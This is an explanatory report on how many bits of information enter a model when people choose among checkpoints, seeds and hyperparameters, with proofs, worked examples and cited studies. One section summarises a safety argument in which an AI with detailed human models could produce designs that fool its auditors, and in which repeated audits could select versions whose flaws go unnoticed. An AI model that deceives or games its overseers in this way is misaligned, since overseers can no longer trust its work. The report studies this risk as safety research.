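# How many bits of information enter a model when people choose its checkpoints and hyperparameters

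## What is being counted, and why does it matter?

People shape a machine-learning model by training it and by choosing which version to keep. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps based on data or a reward. To choose a version, people run the training several times, or with different settings, then compare the results and keep one. Both training and selection can carry information about people into the model. A chatbot obviously gets such information from training, because it learns from text that people wrote. Data-free training uses only rules, formal problems, simulations or self-play, without human-made examples, but somebody still chooses which of the resulting models to keep. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, can measure the information in that choice.

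Suppose a team uses no human text to train a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. The program starts from random parameters and the axioms of arithmetic. It invents statements, tries to prove them and learns from the attempts. The team runs the training eight times, looks over the eight provers and keeps the one it likes best. How much information about the team does that prover carry?

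*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes a prover of roughly this sort, called Minimo. It starts from a randomly initialised network and the axioms of one domain (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). The same network proposes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs, and training steers it towards conjectures that are hard for it but still within its reach. It trains on no human theorems. People were still involved in smaller ways. The researchers capped the length of a conjecture at 150 tokens, and they tested the prover on theorems from a logic textbook and from a teaching game for the proof language Lean. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) sets out to explain self-play provers that use large language models, which normally learn from a great deal of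 human writing before self-play begins. The question about the eight provers therefore applies most clearly to a prover like Minimo.

### Candidates and sources

The eight provers are the *candidates*. A candidate is any of the trained models, checkpoints or settings that someone chooses among. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training, so a single run saved eight times would also offer eight candidates. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the step-by-step adjustment of parameters (gradient training) doesn't change, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, the size of the model, or the weight of one reward against another. The *evaluation set* is the fixed collection of examples or tests on which people score the candidates. Papers also call it a validation set, holdout or test set.

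In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took public checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and trained each further on arithmetic problems with rewards that depended on a coin toss. Every run lasted 500 steps and used the same learning rate. They did eight runs from each checkpoint, with different random seeds (the numbers that start off a program's random draws), and scored every result on the same 200 problems. From one checkpoint that began at 13.5% accuracy, four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, but comparing the eight scores and keeping the best run brings such information in, so Mao and colleagues treat training and choosing as separate operations.

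In their case, the choice can reveal something about the verifier, the procedure that marks an answer right or wrong. With the eight provers, it can reveal the team's own taste, and elsewhere it may reveal the labels in an evaluation set. This report uses the word *source* for whatever the choice may reveal. It matters which source is meant, because a team that keeps the prover with the most checked theorems reveals something about its test theorems and perhaps nothing about whether it likes short proofs.

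### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Shannon (1957), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a reissue of the 1948 paper that founded information theory, credits the word to J. W. Tukey. A choice among equally likely alternatives contains a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of alternatives. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* gives the example of 16 possible messages, which makes four bits because 16 is two to the fourth power. Choosing which of eight provers to keep makes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers, each halving the list, are enough to identify the one kept.

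Choices are rarely so even, and *entropy* deals with the uneven ones. Write K for the number of the prover that the team keeps and p(k) for the probability that this number is k. The entropy of K is the average number of bits that it takes to state the outcome:

H(K) = Σ p(k) · log2(1/p(k))

If an outsider has no idea which of the eight will win, every p(k) is 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits. If the outsider gives the last version a 1/2 chance, because last versions tend to be improved, and splits the rest equally among the other seven, the entropy drops to about 2.4 bits. If the outsider is certain which version will win, the entropy is zero.

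Entropy says how unpredictable the choice is, which is not yet information about the team. A team that rolls an eight-sided die produces 3 bits of entropy and gives nothing away. *Mutual information* takes out that noise. With V for the source,

I(V;K) = H(K) − H(K|V)

where H(K|V) is the entropy that K still has, on average, for someone who knows V. Let provers 1 to 4 write terse proofs and provers 5 to 8 spell out every step. Let the team be equally likely to prefer either style, and let it pick at random among the four that suit it. The choice then has 3 bits of entropy. Someone who knows the team's taste still faces 2 of them, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The quantity is symmetric, so 1 bit is also what the outsider learns about the taste from hearing the number, and in this example that is everything there was to learn. The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list the property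 that separates the die from the taste: mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

These quantities are averages over what an outsider considers possible beforehand. The probabilities describe the outsider's uncertainty about the team's taste, which is not itself random. An outsider who already knows that the team likes terse proofs learns nothing about its taste when it keeps a terse prover. The mutual information is then zero, even though the team's taste determined which prover it kept.

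*Conditional mutual information* measures the same quantity for an outsider who already knows some further fact. If the eight provers are shuffled, outsiders no longer know which number goes with which style. Hearing only that the team kept number 5 then tells them nothing about V, so I(V;K) = 0. An outsider who can inspect all eight provers still learns the full bit, so I(V;K|C) = 1, where C is the whole collection of candidates.

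Conditioning on C also separates the effect of the choice from the effect of training. If the team had rewarded all eight provers for terseness during training, every candidate would have that preference before anyone chose, and the count given C would exclude it. This count is called *selection bits*, and it is the mutual information between the source and the selected candidate, given the candidate set. Mao and colleagues write it as I(V; C_K | C), where C_K is the selected candidate.

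Processing Y cannot add information about V. If Z is computed from Y without looking at V again, then I(V;Z) is at most I(V;Y). The team can compress the prover it kept, copy it to a thousand machines or let it train for another month on its own conjectures, and the result will contain no more information about the team's taste than the prover did when the team kept it. This no longer holds if someone consults the team again. Processing can also lose information, though a reversible step such as renaming the file loses none.

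Shannon pointed out that choosing a base for the logarithm means choosing a unit. Base 2 gives bits, which suit anything that can be pictured as yes-or-no questions. Base e gives natural units, or *nats*, which many theorems about learning use because they are easier to work with in derivatives and integrals. One nat is about 1.443 bits and one bit is about 0.693 nats, so a choice among eight equally likely provers carries 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. Papers often write "log" without a base for either unit, so it is easy to put bits into a formula written for nats and be off by a factor of 1.44.

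### Why anyone would want the number to be low

AI safety researchers first became interested in this question because they worried about how to check an AI system's work. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked for more research on advanced AI that works without human models, meaning learned models of what people approve of or how they think. Kumar worked at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety.

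Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs the transit network of a new city. Its makers are fairly sure, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether to build the network depends on what the system knows, because inspectors can only see whether a design looks good to them. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of human approval, looking good is weaker evidence, especially if a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. In their terms, human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditing process, which makes the audit less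 independent. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test from past papers instead of from the material, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

The essay uses mutual information a second time, between the system's *knowledge* and human preferences, to discuss bugs. Some part of a first advanced system will probably differ from what its designers intended, and they would rather have the error in a system that knows little about what people value. As a toy case, the essay considers an objective with the wrong sign. A system that pursues the opposite of puzzle-solving would be bad, but one that pursues the opposite of what people care about seems much worse. A good psychological model of humans would also help a system work out which mistakes its overseers are likely to make.

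Choosing a prover can introduce risk even if the prover grew out of axioms, which seems the safest case. If auditors find a flawed design, they will reject it, debug the system and audit the next version. Repeated often enough, this process favours versions whose flaws the auditors do not notice, even if no version contains a model of a human. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, and keeping one prover out of eight is a small instance of it.

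They nevertheless hold that this pressure is weaker, and so less worrying, than optimisation inside training, because a system with human models meets the in-loop kind more often. They offer no measurement, but the point is plausible, since a training run may make many thousands of updates while a team makes a handful of choices. However, it assumes that each update and each choice have effects of comparable size, and a choice among finished models replaces every parameter at once. They do not claim that anyone can eliminate the leak, and they concede that even an abstract task such as puzzle-solving contains some information about whoever designed the puzzles.

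Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, took a different view in a later conversation with Garrabrant. He argued that a system needs some information about human preferences before it can do anything people like, and that a system without human models would struggle with many useful tasks. He also thought that people could gain a lot of efficiency from the bits they put in, and that learning general reasoning through something like evolution, without human examples, would be very hard by comparison. On this view, a useful system needs many bits about what people want, so keeping them out is a poor goal. Shah would still steer AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering, which need less human modelling than sales does, but he saw little chance of succeeding with hardly any human modelling and wanted more work on human oversight instead.

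In the same conversation, Garrabrant tentatively accepted that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, whereas feedback on how the system arrived at them brings in a lot about the person who gives it. So two teams choosing among the same eight provers may let in different information if one counts checked theorems and the other keeps the prover whose proofs it most enjoys reading. Shah guessed that feedback on process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (he said that he had made the number up) and add about 1% in a sales system. Garrabrant agreed that the extra mutual information in the sales case would be very small, but he suspected that it might still bring the system closer to manipulation.

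The disagreement is partly about quantities that neither side measured. How many bits can a choice carry when the candidates are fixed in advance, and how many when the team designs each new one after seeing how the last one did? How does that compare with the number of bits that a dataset of human writing carries into a model? Does the number of bits measure how much people influence the result? Kumar and Garrabrant's ranking of the outer loop below the inner one depends especially on the last answer, because a low count supports the ranking only if few bits also mean little influence.

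## Why can a choice among N candidates carry at most log2 N bits?

When the candidates are fixed in advance, a choice among them can tell an outsider no more than which one won. Mao and colleagues prove the resulting limit as a lemma. Let C be the set of N candidates, K the index of the one that the team keeps, C_K that candidate itself, and V the source. Then

I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log2 N

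The leftmost quantity is the selection bits. The lemma holds however the team chooses, whether by score, taste or coin toss. The bound also doesn't depend on the size of the candidates, so a choice among eight models with a trillion parameters each carries at most 3 bits.

### The proof

Start with I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; K | C). Anyone who has all the candidates and hears the index can look up the model that the team kept, so C and K together determine C_K. This is the rule that processing cannot add information, applied with C known throughout. To derive it, expand the information that K and C_K jointly give about V in both possible orders:

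I(V; K | C) + I(V; C_K | C, K) = I(V; C_K | C) + I(V; K | C, C_K)

The term I(V; C_K | C, K) is zero because C and K determine C_K. The term I(V; K | C, C_K) is never negative, so dropping both terms gives the inequality. The two sides can differ only if the set contains duplicates. For example, if provers 3 and 6 are the same file, only the index distinguishes them.

Next, I(V; K | C) ≤ H(K | C). By definition,

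I(V; K | C) = H(K | C) − H(K | C, V)

and the subtracted term is an average of log2(1/p) over probabilities p that never exceed 1, so it cannot be negative. It is zero when the candidates and the source settle the choice completely, as when a team always keeps the top scorer and no two candidates tie.

It remains to show that H(K | C) ≤ log2 N. The entropy is the average of log2(1/p(k)), weighted by p(k). Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of 1/p(k), weighted by p(k), is the number of indices with nonzero probability, which is at most N. The entropy reaches log2 N only when all N indices are equally likely.

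All three steps can hold with equality. For example, if a team has one of eight equally likely preferences, and each preference leads it to choose a different prover, its choice carries exactly 3 bits. Lowering the general bound therefore requires further assumptions about the choice.

### What the candidates already hold

Selection bits don't count the information that training put into every candidate, which can be far more than the choice adds. If a true-or-false evaluation set has 200 labels set by fair coin tosses, and eight models have all memorised them, whichever model the team keeps holds 200 bits about the labels, but the selection bits are zero.

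For the total in the kept model, the candidates' own information goes back in:

I(V; C_K) ≤ I(V; C) + I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; C) + log2 N

If the candidates are independent of the source, I(V; C) is zero and the bound becomes the unconditional I(V; C_K) ≤ log2 N. That independence has to be argued for, as Mao and colleagues do for their coin-toss training.

Two training runs that differ only in their verifier produce identical models if training never consults the verifier and the reward comes from a coin toss. Both runs have the same starting parameters, the same problems in the same order, and the same random draws, including the coin tosses. At the first step, the two models are identical, so they give the same response, receive the same reward, and get the same update. They are therefore identical at the second step and, by induction, at every later step. The distribution of training outcomes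 therefore doesn't depend on the verifier. If the verifier V is drawn at random from a range of possible verifiers, independently of everything that goes into training, the finished candidates contain no information about it. Choosing among eight such candidates can then add at most 3 bits about the verifier.

Researchers may still grade the model during training, as long as the grades do not affect the updates, the schedule or the random draws. The inputs must also be jointly independent of the verifier. For example, two coin tosses used in training might always agree under one verifier and always disagree under another. Each toss would look fair on its own, but the pair would reveal the verifier. The theorem also takes the starting checkpoint and the training procedure as given. If somebody chose those earlier using labelled tests, information from that choice may already be in every candidate.

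Mao and colleagues treat the verifier as random, even though nobody is unsure how arithmetic works, because the more obvious formula gives zero bits for any model. That formula measures the mutual information between the model and the correct answer once the problem is known. An arithmetic problem determines its answer, so the answer has no entropy left, and the mutual information is zero even for a model trained on the answer key. The count is therefore meaningful only relative to a set of verifiers that might have been used.

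Training can be independent of one source of information but depend on another. A prover like Minimo learns from whether its proofs succeed, so its training depends on the rules of the logic. It may still be independent of the team's taste in proofs, in which case the 3-bit bound holds for information about that taste.

The log2 N limit also covers only the information that the choice adds to the kept model. If a team publishes all eight scores on a 200-problem test, those scores could carry up to 61 bits, because each has 201 possible values.

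### Uneven choices and noisy judges

The true figure is often well below log2 N. Suppose an outsider gives one of the eight provers a 90% chance of being kept and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other seven. The entropy of the choice is

0.9 · log2(1/0.9) + 0.1 · log2(70) ≈ 0.137 + 0.613 = 0.75 bits

which is a quarter of the maximum. News that the favourite won is worth only 0.15 bits. News that one particular long shot won is worth 6.1 bits, if the source alone decided the matter. That is more than log2 8, and it does not contradict the lemma, which limits the average over all outcomes. On a single occasion a surprising choice can reveal more than 3 bits.

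A choice among N candidates carries fewer than log2 N bits when some candidates are more likely to be chosen than others. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study an analyst who computes many estimates from one dataset and reports the largest. If there are 1,000 estimates and all are pure noise, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the choice carries log2 1000, or about 10 bits, about the noise in the dataset. Russo and Zou then gave one estimate a higher true value than the rest and simulated the choice as that value increased. That estimate was selected more reliably, and the entropy of the choice fell. The same should hold for models, because a candidate that is far better than its rivals would score highest on almost any evaluation set, so choosing it reveals little about the noise in the particular set used.

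A judge's mistakes also lower the figure, by raising H(K | C, V). *Best-of-Evidence* (2026), on choosing among candidates when checks are only partial, considers a yes-or-no fact that reaches the judge correctly with probability ρ. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the judge receives 1 − H_b(ρ) bits, where H_b(ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ.

Suppose eight provers cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as terse or wordy, and the team is equally likely to want any of the eight. An assistant chooses for the team and misreads each of the three preferences independently with probability ρ = 0.1. Each preference then contributes 0.53 bits, so the choice carries 1.6 bits instead of the 3 it would carry without errors. The assistant still gets all three preferences right 73% of the time. If ρ were one half, the choice would carry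 no information about what the team wants.

Whether a fluctuation in scores counts as noise depends on which source of information we consider. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much benchmark scores fluctuate during the training of language models. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters, accuracy on the benchmark ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 percentage points. A team that keeps the top scorer of those 30 may learn very little about which checkpoint is really better. But if the source is the labels of that benchmark, the fluctuation isn't noise, because the labels fix every candidate's score. The choice could then carry close to log2 30, or 4.9 bits, mostly about quirks of the test, which is the kind of information that leads to evaluation overfitting.

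### Ties and near-identical checkpoints

Checkpoints from one run tend to be similar, but this reduces the number of bits a choice among them can carry only to the extent that they give the same answers. Suppose 31 checkpoints agree on all but two questions of a true-or-false test. The questions they agree on add the same amount to every score, so only the labels of the other two can affect which checkpoint scores highest. The choice therefore carries at most 2 bits about the labels, while log2 31 is almost 5.

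Russo and Zou show that when an analyst ranks m equally promising candidates and picks at random among the top m0, the choice carries log2(m/m0) bits. If four of eight candidates tie for first place and the team breaks the tie at random, the choice carries log2(8/4) = 1 bit.

Real checkpoints can score close together. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned language models, mostly on small sets of mathematical problems, and saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run, so log2 N lies between 3.3 and 5. Across 75 runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points. That is about one question on an evaluation set of 32, so ties should be common, and about eleven questions on their full sets of roughly 300.

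In 60 of Chang and colleagues' mathematical runs, choosing with the full set of questions instead of 32 raised the selected checkpoint's accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points. But they could not show that choosing by accuracy beat always keeping the last checkpoint, which carries zero bits because the choice doesn't depend on any results. The estimated gain was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

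They also tried a rule that uses the questions in the evaluation set but not their labels. It finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint that agrees with those answers most often. Apart from random tie-breaks, the questions and the checkpoints determine the choice, so it carries zero bits about the labels. On the separate test questions, the rule's estimated gain over the last checkpoint was 0.15 points, again too small to distinguish from zero. In these runs, choosing a checkpoint with bits from the labels had no visible advantage over this rule.

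### A random search over 100,000 settings

Suppose a team draws 200 hyperparameter settings at random from a grid of 100,000, trains a model with each and keeps the best. The team's choice can put at most log2 200, or 7.6, bits about the evaluation set into the model. Identifying the winning setting in the full grid takes log2 100,000, or 16.6, bits, but it would be a mistake to count them all. The other 9 bits come from the random draw, which cut the list from 100,000 to 200 without using the evaluation set.

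Data compression uses the same fact. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) compresses a neural network by drawing a list of candidate weights from a shared random generator and recording the index of the one chosen. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes a version for language model outputs, in which the sender tries up to N random seeds and transmits the index of one that works. For 200 seeds, the message is 8 bits long, rounded up to whole bits. A colleague with the team's generator, code and data could rebuild the winning model from such a message if training runs identically each time.

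In compression, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the information that the receiver gains, as *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples* (2021) points out. Likewise, the team would have to train all 100,000 settings to bring in the full 16.6 bits, and about a trillion models to bring in 40. As far as bits go, this supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that choosing among finished systems is a weaker channel than training, at least while the candidates are fixed.

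An outsider who sees only the winning setting, and none of the 199 losers, learns even less. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) studies sampling n answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest reward. It measures how far the winner's distribution departs from that of a single random draw, using the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It proves that log n − (n−1)/n nats, which earlier papers had given as the exact divergence, is only an upper limit.

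The limit also applies to the search if the 200 draws are independent and each possible source ranks the settings without ties. The divergence from a random draw, averaged over the possible sources, is at least the mutual information between source and winner. For n = 200, the formula gives 6.2 bits. Only someone who also knows which settings the winner beat can learn the remaining 1.4 of the log2 200 ≈ 7.6 bits.

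The figure can be far lower when candidates repeat. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which earns a higher reward. The divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however many samples the model produces, but the value given by the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

This argument assumes that the candidates were drawn independently of the source. If the team had chosen its grid ranges based on earlier tests on the same evaluation set, the 200 candidates would already carry information about it, and I(V; C) would again equal the sum.

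### Several choices in a row

Teams seldom make only one choice. Say that the team picks one of its 200 settings, then one of eight random seeds for that setting, then one of 31 checkpoints from that run. There are 200 × 8 × 31 = 49,600 models it could end up with. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the limit is

log2 200 + log2 8 + log2 31 ≈ 7.6 + 3.0 + 5.0 = 15.6 bits

The sum is also an upper limit when the choices are related, because the joint entropy of several variables never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies. For example, if the last checkpoint nearly always wins, choosing the checkpoint adds almost no information. The total also cannot exceed the entropy of the source. If the choices can reveal only one yes-or-no preference, they carry at most 1 bit in total.

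This count applies even if the team doesn't train all 49,600 models. It can compare the 200 settings with one seed each, run the other seven seeds only for the winner, and then choose among the checkpoints of the best run. The model it keeps is still one of the 49,600 candidates it fixed before seeing any scores. The count doesn't apply if the team invents new settings after seeing how the old ones did, because it then has no fixed list of candidates.

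## How many bits pass when each trial depends on the last?

A team that designs each run after seeing the last one can put far more bits into a model than the logarithm of the number of runs. Suppose one hyperparameter, the reward weight on short proofs, controls how detailed a prover's proofs are. The weight can take 1,048,576 (2^20) values, and higher values make the proofs terser. An outsider thinks each value is equally likely to suit the team best. In each run, the team trains a prover at the middle remaining value and checks whether its proofs are too wordy. If they are, the team rules out that value and all lower ones; otherwise, it rules out all higher ones. Each run halves the list, so 20 runs leave one value. An outsider who is told that value learns 20 bits about the team's taste, while the logarithm of the number of runs, log2 20, is only 4.3.

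This is an *adaptive search*, meaning that later candidates depend on earlier results. The log2 N lemma still holds, but it limits only what the final choice adds. Unless the answer is the highest value, the team has already trained a prover at the value it ends with, so it keeps one of its 20 models. The list of 20 already reveals most of the taste. Each weight on the list depends on the answer before it, so anyone who sees the list can work out the first 19 answers. The candidates therefore hold 19 bits, and the final choice adds 1.

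To count the bits for the whole search, we therefore have to treat every model the team could have reached as a candidate. The team's plan covers more than a million possible provers, though the team trains only 20 of them.

### Counting the transcript

Let R be everything that the team settles before the first answer: the code, the training data, the random draws and the method for designing the next trial. Let A be the *transcript*, the full record of the answers A_1 to A_T. Each new trial depends only on R and the answers so far, so R and A together determine the final model M. Information about the source V can then reach M only through A:

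I(V; M | R) ≤ I(V; A | R) ≤ H(A | R)

The chain rule splits the entropy of the transcript into one term per answer, and each term is at most the logarithm of the number of possible answers, a_t:

H(A | R) = Σ H(A_t | A_1, …, A_(t−1), R) ≤ Σ log2 a_t

Twenty yes-or-no answers therefore carry at most 20 bits, however the team designs its trials. If the search can reach S settings, log2 S is another limit, and the smaller of the two applies. Twenty yes-or-no answers about a list of 1,000 settings carry at most 10 bits, and five such answers about 100,000 settings carry at most 5. If R is independent of the source, these limits also hold for I(V;M), the total information in the final model.

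Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use the same count to control evaluation overfitting. They give hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example of adaptive holdout reuse. In their model, an analysis is a sequence of steps, each of which takes the data and the outputs of all earlier steps. If the earlier outputs fit into k bits, the next step can receive at most 2^k different combinations of them. The numbers of possible outputs multiply from step to step, so the bits add. A step can stand for a decision by the analyst even if nobody has written down the rule behind it, so the count also covers a researcher who acts on hunches.

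These limits hold on average. Dwork and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for nearly every outcome. With probability at least 1 − β, the record reveals at most log2(1/β) bits more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible records. For 20 yes-or-no answers, the chance of revealing more than 30 bits is at most one in 1,000.

An analyst can easily count too few possible results by leaving out those that other data would have led to. Russo and Zou describe an analyst, Bob, who has the weights of 1,000 people at three times and the activity of 2,000 of their genes. He plots some averages and decides to study only the weight change between the last two times. He then drops the less active half of the genes and reports the strongest of the remaining 1,000 correlations. With other data, Bob might have picked any of three weight changes and any of the 2,000 genes, so Russo and Zou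 count 6,000 possible results, or 12.6 bits. Counting only the final 1,000 correlations would give 10 bits.

### How much one answer can carry

For an evaluation set of 10,000 examples, the ceiling on a single answer depends on the kind of feedback:

| Feedback on one model | Possible answers | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best so far, or not | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy rounded to a whole per cent | 101 | 6.7 |
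| Exact accuracy | 10,001 | 13.3 |
| A comment of 30 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000^30 | 468 |
| Right or wrong for every example | 2^10,000 | 10,000 |

Exact accuracy on n examples has n + 1 possible values, from none right to all right, which gives log2(n+1) bits. The last row can leak the labels themselves. If the examples are true-or-false questions, a single list of which answers were right reveals every label to anyone who has the model's answers.

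A person's impression from reading a model's outputs has no fixed list of possible values, so it is easier to count the decisions the person makes afterward. The impression affects the final model only through those decisions, so it passes on at most the sum of log2(number of options) over them. For example, an engineer who reads 500 proofs and then picks one of four reward weights passes on at most 2 bits.

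Ordinary searches may stay far below these ceilings. The halving search reaches its limit because each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and every transcript leads to a different model. Scores are more predictable than those answers. If a model gets 90% of such examples right in general, the number it gets right out of 10,000 typically varies by about 30 from one evaluation set to another. To an outsider who knows the 90% figure, the score has an entropy of about 7 bits, roughly half the 13.3 bits it would have if every possible score were equally likely. Later scores are often even easier to predict, because a small change to a setting tends to change few of the model's answers.

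A team may also ignore most of the information it receives. If it uses an exact accuracy only to check whether it beats the previous best, at most 1 of the 13.3 bits can affect what the team does. Different transcripts can also end at the same model, as when several sequences of trials lead to the same good learning rate, and then nobody can tell from the model which sequence the team followed.

### Counting improvements exactly

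Most attempts to improve a good model fail, so a record of "improved" and "not improved" can take far fewer forms than its length would allow. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) counts these records for AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent could submit up to 50 models and was told only whether each one beat the best so far. The search ended early if the agent reached seven improvements.

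The model submitted first always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The other 49 answers could form 2^49 different strings, which suggests a limit of 49 bits. But the model at the seventh improvement depends only on when the six later improvements happened. Six positions out of 49 can occur in

C(49,6) = 13,983,816

ways, and the logarithm of this number is 23.7 bits. The same formula gives zero bits for the model at the first improvement, 5.6 for the second and 14.2 for the fourth. If nobody knows beforehand how many improvements there will be, the possibilities for one to seven improvements add up to about 16.1 million, or 23.9 bits.

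If the agent had fixed its 50 models in advance, the limit would have been log2 50, or 5.6 bits, even with the same feedback. Much of the difference comes from the failures, because an agent that has failed eight times in a row may try something quite different from one that has failed once. The timing of an improvement can therefore affect the next model.

Dwork and colleagues use a similar count for a procedure called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout until it has answered yes a set number of times. With up to m questions and at most B yeses, there are no more than m^B possible records of answers. The answers to a thousand questions, with at most ten yeses, therefore carry at most 100 bits instead of 1,000. Adding a number accurate to 0.01 to each yes adds about 6.6 bits each time.

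### Grid search, Bayesian optimisation and population-based training

*Grid search* tries every setting on a fixed list, so it isn't adaptive. Choosing one of 100 settings passes at most 6.6 bits, however precise the scores are. If the team then searches a finer grid of 100 settings around the winner, its final choice could be any of 10,000 settings, and the limit rises to 13.3 bits. That is higher than the 7.6 bits it would get by taking log2 of the 200 models it trained.

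*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick a promising setting to try next. Because it uses the exact scores, 50 trials scored by accuracy on 10,000 examples give a transcript limit of 664 bits. The number of settings usually gives a much lower limit. With four hyperparameters and 100 possible values for each, there are 100 million settings, so the limit is 26.6 bits. If the values are not restricted to a grid and the program stores each as a 32-bit number, the limit is 128 bits.

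*Population-based training* trains several models side by side. At intervals, it replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest and randomly changes the copies' hyperparameters. Suppose there are 20 models and ten rounds of copying, which divide the training into eleven stretches. In each stretch, one of the 20 models was the ancestor of the final one. If the random changes don't depend on the scores, the list of ancestors determines the final model, so the model carries at most 11 × log2 20, or 47.5, bits from the scores. A single choice among 20 finished models would carry at most 4.3 bits. Population-based training can pass more bits with the same number of models because it selects repeatedly during training.

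### Counting decisions in a training log

Manual debugging is the hardest search to count because few teams publish their decisions. Meta did so for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full day-to-day logbook. According to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, the logbook has 114 pages and the training lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The model learned from human text, so its training wasn't data-free, but the logbook shows how often people step in during one large run.

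*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. The engineers removed the faulty machines and resumed from the last saved checkpoint. These restarts add essentially no bits, because what the engineers did depended on the hardware and not on anyone's taste or test labels.

When the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also lowered the cap on the size of gradients from 1.0 to 0.3, switched to a simpler optimiser and back, reset a scaling factor that protects small numbers from rounding to zero, and moved to a newer version of their training software. Zhang and colleagues plot the learning rate but don't say how many times they changed it by hand. The count below assumes 20 changes, and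 it also assumes the number of options for each decision.

| Decision | Number | Assumed options | Most bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after a hardware failure | 105 or more | 1 | 0 |
| Whether to step in, once a day | 63 | 2 | 63 |
| Change of learning rate | 20 (assumed) | 8 checkpoints × 8 rates | 120 |
| Other changes, each counted once | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | | | 198 |

The total depends more on the number of decisions than on the number of options. Doubling the number of options at each learning rate change adds 20 bits, while doubling the number of changes adds 120. The engineers' decisions probably carried at most a few hundred bits.

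The true figure is probably much lower, because the engineers had little freedom in many of these decisions. Zhang and colleagues looked for checkpoints where the scaling factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the final layer's activations shrank instead of growing without limit. Someone with the same readings could have predicted many of the restart points, and to that extent the choices reveal nothing further about the engineers.

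A model retrained from random parameters still receives bits from earlier training if the team uses what it learned. OpenAI trained its agents for the video game Dota 2 through self-play and later ran a second training called Rerun. *Paper 37* (2020), a set of notes on the appendix to OpenAI's report, records that the team used lessons from the earlier training to simplify Rerun's hyperparameter schedule. The team changed only four key settings during Rerun: the learning rate, a term that encourages varied play, the degree to which players share rewards, and how far into the future rewards count when crediting an action.

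That schedule can carry information from the earlier search into a model that shares no parameters with the earlier one. If the team changed each of the four settings five times, with 16 possible moments and 16 possible values for each change, the schedule could hold up to 160 bits. At most 160 bits could then pass from the earlier search to Rerun, unless the team also used something else it had learned, such as a change to the code or the reward.

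## What happens when the same evaluation set is used again and again?

Whenever a team scores a model on an evaluation set and acts on the result, its choice may reflect something true only of the examples in that set. After many rounds, the team's best score can be well above what the same model would get on new examples. *Adaptive data analysis* is the study of this problem, in which earlier results from a dataset influence what an analyst tests on it next. Its theorems bound evaluation overfitting in terms of the number of bits in a transcript.

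### Accidents of one sample

These theorems count only the information a search gains about the chance features of one sample, so they leave out much of what it may gain about people in general. Suppose 80% of mathematicians prefer the shorter of two proofs. A team collects 10,000 such judgements as an evaluation set, and the shorter proof wins in 80.6% of them. Any other sample of that size would also show the general preference, but the extra 0.6 points come from whom the team happened to ask.

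Russo and Zou define the signal in a dataset as whatever a replication would preserve, and the noise as whatever changes from one replication to the next. They measure how much a choice depends on the noise, which they call "bad information usage". Their mathematics treats the population as fixed and only the sample as random. Almost any sample would have shown that mathematicians like short proofs, so a search that finds this preference uses almost no bad information. But for an outsider who is unsure what mathematicians like, the search has added information about people to the model.

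A search can therefore pick up a lot of information about people without overfitting the evaluation set, or overfit badly without picking up any, as when the labels are coin tosses.

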